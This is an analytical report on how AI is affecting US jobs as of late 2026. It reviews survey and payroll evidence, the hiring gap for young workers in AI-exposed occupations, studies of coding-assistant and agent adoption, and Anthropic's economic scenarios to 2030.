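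They re-estimated two published comparisons from the Current Population Survey, the Budget Lab's for early 2022 to early 2026 and the economist Bharat Chandar's for late 2022 to early 2025. For each, they calculated the largest response that the margin of error allows.

| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of exposed jobs relative to others, best estimate | +1.3% | +0.6% |
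| Range compatible with the data (95% interval) | −4.9% to +7.9% | −4.8% to +6.5% |
| Largest response compatible with the data | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Response under full conversion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

In both columns the largest possible response is above the benchmark, so neither comparison can exclude full conversion. But the best estimates point slightly the other way, with exposed jobs growing a little faster than others, and the data are also compatible with no effect or a sizeable gain.

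The Budget Lab result narrowly fails to exclude full conversion, and details of the calculation matter. When Meng and Chen removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, the upper bound was 0.38. An earlier run of that variation, which estimated the margin of error from 499 random resamplings of the data, had excluded full conversion. When they reran it with almost two million resamplings, it no longer did.

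The bounds also depend on Meng and Chen's assumption that a job with twice the exposure uses AI for twice the share of its hours. If that share rose with exposure more than 10 per cent more steeply than they assume, the Budget Lab comparison would exclude full conversion. Survey data for 22 broad occupational groups suggest that it rises only about a quarter as steeply as they assume, which would make the null results even less informative, but such broad data can't establish how AI use varies between individual occupations. Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they chose some of their methods after seeing the results.

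### Why a saving of 2 per cent is hard to see

If AI saves 500 workers in exposed jobs 4 per cent of their hours and saves another 500 workers nothing, the average saving is 2 per cent. Under full conversion, where employers cut jobs for all the hours saved, the 500 exposed jobs become 480. To detect this with confidence, a researcher must measure the gap between the two groups to within less than 4 per cent, but the margin of error in the two household survey comparisons is about 6 per cent either way. If employers cut jobs for only a quarter of the hours saved, the 500 jobs become 495, a drop far too small for the survey to detect.

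The margin is so wide because occupations grow and shrink for many reasons. When Meng and Chen ran Chandar's comparison on 2015 to 2017, before generative AI, exposed jobs fell about 4 per cent behind the others. That gap is about as large as full conversion would have produced between late 2022 and early 2025. Payroll data are more precise, but they can't easily separate AI from other causes either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's growth rates of 1.1 and 2.0 per cent a year imply a gap of about 3 per cent since ChatGPT's launch, and AI could explain anywhere from none to all of it.

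About 160 million people work in the United States, so even 2 per cent of jobs is about 3.2 million. If that many people had lost their jobs and were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be almost 2 percentage points higher than otherwise. National figures are therefore a useful check on the worst case, although they don't show what unemployment would have been without AI.

### Weak hiring and missing jobs

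US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0 per cent, but the rest of the jobs report was poor. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and revisions removed another 78,000 from September and October. Unemployment fell only because people left the workforce, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The workforce shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. A clerk who loses her job and stops looking for work lowers employment without raising unemployment, so a low unemployment rate is good evidence against mass layoffs but not against a slow decline in employment.

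Little in the November figures points specifically to AI. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, 31,000, and bartenders and cooks are among the workers least exposed to AI in Massenkoff and McCrory's data. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey also quotes a more optimistic explanation from Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who wrote in a research note that the economy can't create many jobs because most people who want one already have one.

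*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. It now stands at about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. The report's researchers believe that most of the missing workers were never hired.

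The shortfall of 1.5 million, unlike the fall of 700,000, depends on the choice of trend line. Growth might have slowed after 2019 anyway, particularly if fewer people were available to work. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. A firm that hired 100 analysts in 2021 but needed only 80 would have stopped replacing those who left even without ChatGPT. The report does establish that white-collar work has done worse than other work, and slow displacement by AI would produce the same pattern.

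### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Counting the job cuts that employers attribute to AI seems more direct. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. If everyone who lost these jobs had come from Massenkoff and McCrory's most exposed quarter of workers and were still unemployed, that group's unemployment rate would be about half a percentage point higher, too little for their method to detect. The total is also less than a third of the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023.

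Companies choose which reason to give, however, and they have motives to cite AI. A chief executive who hired too many people can present cuts to investors as a gain in efficiency from AI, which critics call "AI washing". Other companies may cut staff to pay for AI equipment, without AI doing any of the dismissed workers' tasks. Some cuts caused by AI may go uncounted, because a firm may prefer not to tell its remaining staff that software replaced their colleagues.

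In surveys, few firms report AI layoffs, but more do than before. In August 2026 the New York Fed found that 4 per cent of service firms in its regional survey had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. No manufacturer reported any. Executives have tended to expect larger cuts than they make. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents to a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to reduce their headcount, but only 14 per cent reported a reduction a year later, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). The share expecting cuts over the following year has since risen to 39 per cent.

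Goldman's economists also think a wave of AI layoffs is only delayed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that they expect the present "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms hire and dismiss few people, to last another year. Until it ends, most displacement would have to come through jobs that firms don't fill, which layoff counts would miss.

Workers give a different account from companies. The sociologist Jeff Dixon commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, about 6 per cent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 per cent said they had earned a promotion or advancement related to it. Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist,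 was surprised that so few reported losing a job.

But 3 per cent of 160 million workers is 4.8 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. Workers may blame AI for a redundancy that had another cause. Only about 38 people gave this answer, so a few careless replies would noticeably change the result, and YouGov's panel members volunteered and may not be typical. Some of the difference could still be real, because workers may know that software took over their tasks when their employer announced only a restructuring. Dixon's survey also left out people who were out of work, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not yet found another.

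## Are young people being shut out of office jobs, and is AI the cause?

Since late 2022, the number of young Americans working in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen, while their numbers in other jobs have grown. Older workers in the exposed jobs have kept their jobs. The decline is mainly due to employers hiring fewer beginners, rather than dismissing the ones they have. AI probably explains part of the decline, and the evidence is strongest for software, but nobody has established how much.

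### The payroll study

The best-known evidence is a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which they first released in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms employing more than 26 million workers in total. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm that changes payroll provider doesn't look as if it has lost its staff.

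The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divides them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups was about 11 per cent lower than in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three groups it was about 10 per cent higher. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

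Almost half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure is not the share of young people who lost a job. Some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have taken an exposed job. Young people's total employment in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent.

The headline figure has risen with every version, from 13 per cent in August 2025 to 16 per cent in November 2025 and 19 per cent now, but these figures are not comparable. The November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a statistical model that removed any change affecting a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. The 19 per cent comes from the simple division above. By that measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months.

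When Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their model on the latest data with their original rules for choosing firms, the estimated shortfall in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell from about 11 per cent to about 5 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at about 12 per cent. This matters for whether AI is the cause, because the model compares young workers inside the same firm, which is one of the better ways to rule out other explanations.

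### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

A firm's young workforce shrinks quickly when hiring slows, because people keep turning 26. Suppose a company has 40 clerks aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and recruits ten 22-year-olds a year. If it cuts that to seven, it will have 37 young clerks after one year and 28 after four, without dismissing anyone.

Payroll records are consistent with this. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop has been at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But a gap has opened between these occupations in how often firms hire young workers. The Federal Reserve summary *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the employment decline mainly to fewer people moving directly into work from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate.

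In the payroll sample used by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 43.8 per cent of women work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, against 32.4 per cent of men. Young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed jobs, so most of the AI-related difference between them seems to come from which jobs women hold.

### Why beginners?

If AI is responsible, the damage should be worst where people use it to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of Claude use, which distinguish uses that automate work from uses that augment it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automating use. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. Augmenting use was not linked to slower growth for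 young workers, and was linked to slightly faster growth for people over 40. Later releases of the Claude data give much the same result for automation but more mixed results for augmentation.

They also used a language model to score 7,514 job titles on how much each relies on two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge can be learned from books and written procedures, such as the rules for recording a purchase. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which late payer will settle after a friendly phone call. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. This makes sense if AI has learned what is in textbooks but not what workers learn from experience. However, the result for young people is no longer statistically significant after allowing for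 how many graduates each occupation employs, so it may only reflect which jobs employ many graduates.

### Do other records agree?

Government records point in the same direction. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses data that link employers to their employees. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI within each state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025, but only because the firms' young workforce had shrunk. A company that used to hire 30 people a year for a young workforce of 100 has the same hiring rate if it now hires 24 for a workforce of 80.

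Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed fifth in ADP's payroll data, but only 2 points behind in a large census survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs doing better, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers. The payroll finding therefore looks sound for white-collar industries, but it is a poor guide to the whole economy because ADP's sample has too many large firms and cannot show beginners whom small new companies hired instead.

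The monthly household survey is harder to interpret. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) found almost no gap in the survey data up to June 2025, then a gap of about 12 per cent between July 2025 and September 2026. When they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, instead of adding up all the workers, the gap shrank to 2 per cent and was no longer significant.

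### Could something else explain it?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, describe their findings as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. The jobs exposed to AI are mostly well-paid desk jobs, and several other changes affected desk jobs in the same years.

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left their estimate unchanged, at 18 points. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. But their sensitivity measure comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what the 2022 increases did to software companies. Tucker attributes up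 to a quarter of the decline in young people's employment, or about 3 of the 12.4 points, to monetary policy. Meng and Chen found that their own measure worked badly and concluded that they couldn't rule out interest rates.

Adjusting for education weakens the finding more than any other check. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6 and could have been zero. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as lost teaching during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be replacing the knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so 9 and 18 are best treated as the ends of a range.

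The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a related objection. Unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, and the institute takes this as a sign that AI is not the driver, because graduates are much more exposed to AI. That is a reasonable point about the general weakness in the job market, but many exposed jobs, such as receptionist or filing clerk, don't need a degree. Even among occupations with few graduates, the payroll study finds the exposed ones shrinking and the unexposed ones growing.

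**Trends that began before ChatGPT.** During the pandemic, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It has since fallen 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. A return to normal can't explain the other 17, but part of that drop may not be due to AI either. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and other causes probably account for the earlier falls.

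**Remote work.** Beginners are harder to train at a distance, and jobs that people can do from home are often exposed to AI as well. Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, based on online profiles and job advertisements, in which remote work accounts for the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same calculation on payroll data and got the opposite result, with AI exposure accounting for the fall instead of remote work. The disagreement seems to come from the different data, and nobody has resolved it.

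Firms often cut back on beginners in ordinary downturns. Meng and Chen examined how the industries now most exposed to generative AI fared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, using the 21 states with data for all three periods.

| Change in employment | Around 2001 | Around 2008–09 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
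| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative gap | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row adjusts for the change among older workers. Since 2022, young people in exposed industries have fallen about 20 per cent behind young people elsewhere. Older workers in those industries have also fallen about 5 per cent behind older workers elsewhere, which leaves a gap of 16 per cent. Gaps of almost the same size opened around both earlier recessions, long before ChatGPT.

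The earlier gaps came with recessions and the latest did not, so they are weaker evidence against blaming AI than they first appear. In 30 three-year periods outside the 2008–09 recession, the gap was almost always between −8 and +9 per cent. Something unusual has therefore happened to young workers in these industries, but the comparison can't show whether the cause was AI or a delayed reaction to the 2021 hiring boom. Meng and Chen also randomly shuffled the AI-exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, and about 12 per cent of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the real one. The data therefore barely separate exposure to AI from belonging to a white-collar sector.

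Employers who expect to hire fewer beginners mostly blame the economy. Only 16 per cent name AI as the main reason, according to Strada Education Foundation's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*.

### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't should separate its effects from other influences on office work better than comparing occupations does. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses résumés to track 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment at adopters fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. Adopters also removed tasks that AI can do from their junior job advertisements.

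However, a company that recruits AI integrators may already be reorganising for other reasons. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same weakness in the job market for young workers in Denmark, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. That suggests either that something other than AI is the cause or that encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding jobs around it.

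The sharpest disagreement is over software jobs. Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* that firms using Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, were 3 to 5 per cent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, and that beginners accounted for the increase. New recruits also had about 5 per cent more skills outside programming. At these firms, making code easier to produce seems to have created more work than it removed. According to probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, the research team came from LinkedIn and GitHub, which sells Copilot.

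The more serious difficulty is that growing firms may be more likely to buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found this pattern among 5,425 large GitHub customers. In a simple comparison, adoption was associated with 1.8 per cent more software engineers, but the adopters were already growing faster before they bought it.

To get round this problem, the study used the timing of contract reviews. Each customer's contract for GitHub's main product, which isn't an AI tool, had a review date fixed before Copilot went on sale, and salespeople used the review to offer Copilot. Firms with an early review therefore tended to adopt it earlier, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. In the year after a review, adoption rose by 19.3 percentage points and technical hiring fell by about 8 per cent. If the whole fall came from firms that the review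 persuaded to adopt Copilot, technical hiring at those firms fell by about 36 per cent, and hiring of junior software engineers by about 45 per cent. The same firms did not change their hiring of accountants and financial analysts, whose work Copilot doesn't affect.

This is the best causal evidence so far, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error for junior engineers that runs from 1 to 85 per cent. The result covers only firms that bought the tool because of a review, and the engineers they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. Total technical staff did not measurably change within the year. The result still shows that a positive link between adoption and hiring, like the one Baird and colleagues found, can hide a negative effect.

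Most of this evidence is about assistants, and agents became common only recently. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. They took a model calling on other software as a sign of an agent at work. The share of OpenRouter's traffic with such calls rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

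The researchers couldn't see which companies used agents, so they inferred it from share prices. They counted a company as exposed if its share price tended to move with the weekly growth in agent use, after allowing for the market as a whole. They matched 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million job advertisements. A company one standard deviation more exposed than average had 2.11 per cent slower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20 per cent over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, in September 2025, the six-month figure was 4.73 per cent. There was no significant difference before the release. Junior positions accounted for the slowdown, and the estimate for senior ones was too small to distinguish from zero.

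The timing and the concentration on juniors are consistent with agents replacing beginners. The exposure measure is much less reliable, because it is based on 26 weeks of share prices for each company and reflects investors' beliefs, which may include beliefs about the company's general prospects. The effect was also largest in healthcare, which is not an obvious place for companies to adopt agents first. Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring too, since firms sometimes advertise posts they never fill.

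### Where would future experts come from?

Meng and Chen point out that employers also use entry-level jobs to screen people, teach them the firm's routines and build up a pool for promotion. The routine work beginners do covers part of the cost. Suppose a trainee clerk costs the building-supplies firm £26,000 a year in pay and supervision and does invoice work worth £20,000. The firm accepts the £6,000 loss because in three years she will be able to settle disputes and close the month's books. If software can do the invoices for £2,000, her work saves the firm only £2,000 and the loss rises to £24,000.

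At that price the firm may prefer to hire a clerk whom another company has trained, but if every firm does this, nobody trains clerks. The shortage would take years to show. If an occupation takes on 80 beginners a year instead of 100, after ten years it has at most 800 people with under a decade's experience instead of 1,000. Employers may not notice the gap until senior staff retire, and training replacements would then take years.

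This argument is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed the effect it predicts. Meng and Chen's data don't cover training or promotion, and the payroll study uses age as a stand-in for experience. AI could also shorten training, as it seemed to do for novices in the call centre, or become good enough that firms need fewer experts. But a firm that wrongly counts on needing fewer experts can't go back and hire the trainees it turned away in 2026. If experienced people were already becoming scarce, their pay should be rising faster than other workers' in the exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference so far in base pay by age or exposure.

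## How much office work could disappear by 2030?

In the most widely quoted forecast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Economists at Anthropic have since modelled the years to 2030. Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in their most drastic scenario, where AI does about twenty times as much of the economy's work as it did in mid-2026.

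### Amodei's forecast so far

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported the forecast, describes how Amodei and others feared it would happen. Firms would stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their staff with AI agents. Amodei said what "could" happen and gave no probability, so it is hard to judge how accurate the forecast was.

Amodei's statements about job losses have varied since then. In a January 2026 essay he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May he cited the Jevons paradox, Fortune (2026) reported. On this view, if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands to fill the worker's day, and each worker produces ten times as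 much. By June he was warning of "significant enduring job loss" that might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from the same month, says the company cannot tell how much displacement to expect.

The May version works only if customers buy ten times as much. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5 and prices fell in proportion to the labour needed, about a third of the jobs would remain under the formula for a single occupation. Amodei acknowledged that companies can instead do the same work with fewer people, which "leads to things like layoffs".

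Eighteen months after the forecast, US unemployment is 4.0 per cent. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rate of 10 per cent would mean some 10 million more people out of work. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was about 11 per cent lower in June 2026 than in late 2022, a serious fall but far from half. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Economists on a panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, expected a rate of about 4.4 per cent in June 2027. The earliest date in Amodei's range has passed without the predicted rise, but the latest is May 2030.

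### How Anthropic's model works

In September 2026 Anthropic's research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper by Korinek, Jones and three colleagues, including McCrory. Anthropic sells AI, so it gains if people think AI is powerful, and perhaps also if they think most outcomes are manageable. Readers can check the paper for bias to some extent, because it includes its equations and an online version lets anyone change the inputs. Korinek and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations and attach no probabilities to them.

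The model extends the task model of automation and divides workers into two groups. AI affects only the tasks of the first group, knowledge workers, who make up about 62 per cent of the total. This group includes teachers and nurses, so it is wider than office work. The other group includes builders, cooks and drivers.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
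| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Time for a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation | 3 months | 6 months | 13 months |

The last row converts the model's measure of search difficulty into months, using the rule that Korinek and colleagues apply to survey answers.

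Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that AI does in 2030, which is 4 per cent in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and 30 per cent in the extreme one. The paper estimates that the share was about 1.4 per cent in mid-2026, when AI could do 14 per cent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work. AI's share would therefore have to grow about threefold, ninefold or 21-fold, respectively, in three and a half years.

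When AI takes over knowledge tasks, firms need fewer knowledge workers at the current wage. Firms would keep everybody if pay fell far enough at once, but in the model pay closes only half of the remaining gap each year, so they lay some people off. A clerk who loses her job can look for another office job or for other work, such as driving a bus, but in normal times a search outside knowledge work is only 17 per cent as effective as a search within it. Korinek and colleagues derived that figure from US household survey records, in which 19 per cent of unemployed knowledge workers who found a job found it outside knowledge work.

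The substantial and extreme scenarios cut the 17 per cent to 8 and 4, because thousands of clerks would be competing for jobs that other employers haven't created yet. Those employers also advertise only part of the extra jobs each month. Unemployment rises by the number of people knowledge employers have let go minus the number other employers have hired. In the substantial scenario, according to the online version of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, 2.5 per cent of all workers, or roughly 4 million people, have lost their jobs in knowledge work by 2030. About 3 million of them have moved to other occupations, and about 1 million still need to.

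### What the three scenarios produce

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, trillions of 2025 dollars | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Knowledge-work employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
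| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario, in which the economy grows more than three times as fast as at the peak of the 1990s dot-com boom. The model has no separate category for entry-level jobs, so it can't be used to test whether half of them would disappear.

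Even in the extreme scenario, where AI does about half of all knowledge work, knowledge employment falls by only about a fifth. The model treats tasks as complements, so when the economy produces a third more, it also needs more of the knowledge tasks that people still do. For example, if software handled every invoice, businesses would trade more and clerks would have more disputes to settle.

Total pay barely changes in the extreme scenario, although the economy is a third larger. Without AI, workers receive 60 per cent of $33.5 trillion, which is $20.1 trillion. In the extreme scenario they receive 45.2 per cent of $44.4 trillion, which is also $20.1 trillion. The whole gain of $10.9 trillion goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from $13.4 trillion to $24.3 trillion.

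Pay also shifts from knowledge workers to other workers. Knowledge workers earn 11.5 per cent less each and have 21.5 per cent fewer jobs, which cuts their total pay by 31 per cent, or almost $4 trillion. Other workers gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore knowledge workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. That is roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, the US public pension and health programmes for older people. The researchers add that transfers on this scale in response to a new technology have no precedent.

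The unemployment figure depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, if knowledge workers' wages fell immediately to the level at which firms would employ everyone, their unemployment rate would be only 2.6 per cent, but their pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If wages closed only a tenth of the gap to that level each year, pay would hold up and unemployment would reach 24 per cent. So a low unemployment rate in 2030 would not show that office workers were unharmed.

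Average pay also depends on how quickly investors supply new capital, such as data centres. In the extreme scenario the average wage rises by 9.7 per cent, but it falls by 9.2 per cent if the supply of capital is much less responsive. Slower progress in AI can also be worse for workers than these figures suggest. Korinek and colleagues combined the AI capabilities and adoption of the substantial scenario with slow capital and with the extreme scenario's assumptions about autonomy, new tasks and job search. GDP rose by 7.2 per cent, but total labour income fell, and compensating knowledge workers would have used up 84 per cent of the gain.

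### What reviewers objected to

Anthropic asked outside economists, including Acemoglu, Restrepo and Cunningham, to comment on a draft, but did not ask them to endorse it. In response to their comments, the team allowed returns to capital to rise and the two groups' wages to diverge. The online version includes the unresolved objections but does not identify who made each one.

Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model can't produce growth in knowledge employment because it sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. At that value, when AI helps a worker do a task faster, demand for the task rises by less than the time saved. Published estimates of this elasticity lie on both sides of 1, and with a value above 1, workers would move into tasks that AI only assists. Some reviewers also thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought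 experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

Another objection is that the model doesn't follow individual workers. A clerk who becomes a bus driver in the model earns a driver's full wage at once. In the research the paper cites, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 per cent less than before, so the model understates what displacement costs them.

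The model also leaves out demand shocks, which makes its unemployment figures too low. If laid-off clerks stop eating out, restaurants lay off cooks, but in the model cooks only benefit from the growing economy. Some reviewers pointed out that the model also leaves out spending on building data centres, which supports demand in the meantime.

The model also leaves out capable robots, which matters most for the extreme scenario. The 33.6 per cent rise in other workers' wages and the jobs that displaced knowledge workers move into both depend on machines being unable to do manual work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. The model has no government response either, which could slow adoption or support people while they look for work.

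More than one reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 per cent to the economy's stock of ideas by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues say is probably too low. Faster discovery would raise output, but its effect on office jobs would depend on how much of the new work needed people.

The model assumes that displaced workers may search for a long time, but that other occupations keep expanding until they have absorbed them. It can show a long and painful transition, but not a permanent shortage of work. It therefore cannot represent the outcome Amodei warned of in June.

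### What economists and the public expect

The public is much more pessimistic than economists about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In June 2026, 71 per cent of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs.

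The same month, The Wall Street Journal published a survey of 16 economists, half of whom expected no net change in jobs. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* names the five who expected losses: Acemoglu, Restrepo, Rebecca Henderson, Justin Wolfers and Chandar. All five also expected AI to reduce demand for white-collar work.

The question gave no time horizon, and Chandar was thinking of about 50 years. Chandar expects fewer people to work, mainly because AI will make them rich enough not to need to, and doesn't think most people will be unable to find jobs. Reading "five of 16 expect job losses" as a forecast for 2030 would therefore misrepresent at least one of the five.

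The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, members of the public and people with a strong record in forecasting. The economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 14 per cent. In that scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that can do almost any industrial job.

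Even in that world, the median economist expected annual growth of about 3.5 per cent and unemployment of about 6 per cent. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth of 15.4 per cent and unemployment of 11.9 per cent, without any robots. The economists expected firms to adopt AI slowly, as they did with electricity and computers, and shortages of energy and chips to limit growth. Their forecasts of AI progress may already be out of date. They gave a 47 per cent chance to a moderate scenario in which AI can complete five-day coding tasks by 2030, but by November 2026 the best models were finishing software tasks of about that length.

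Korinek and colleagues also surveyed the public through the polling firm Morning Consult, which questioned 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone and how long a displaced worker would need to find a different kind of job. The median respondent expected AI to match a professional at six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 per cent of what it could do.

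The researchers then ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI, 4.2 per cent fewer knowledge jobs and unemployment of 4.6 per cent. The model calculated these figures, and respondents were not asked to forecast unemployment themselves.

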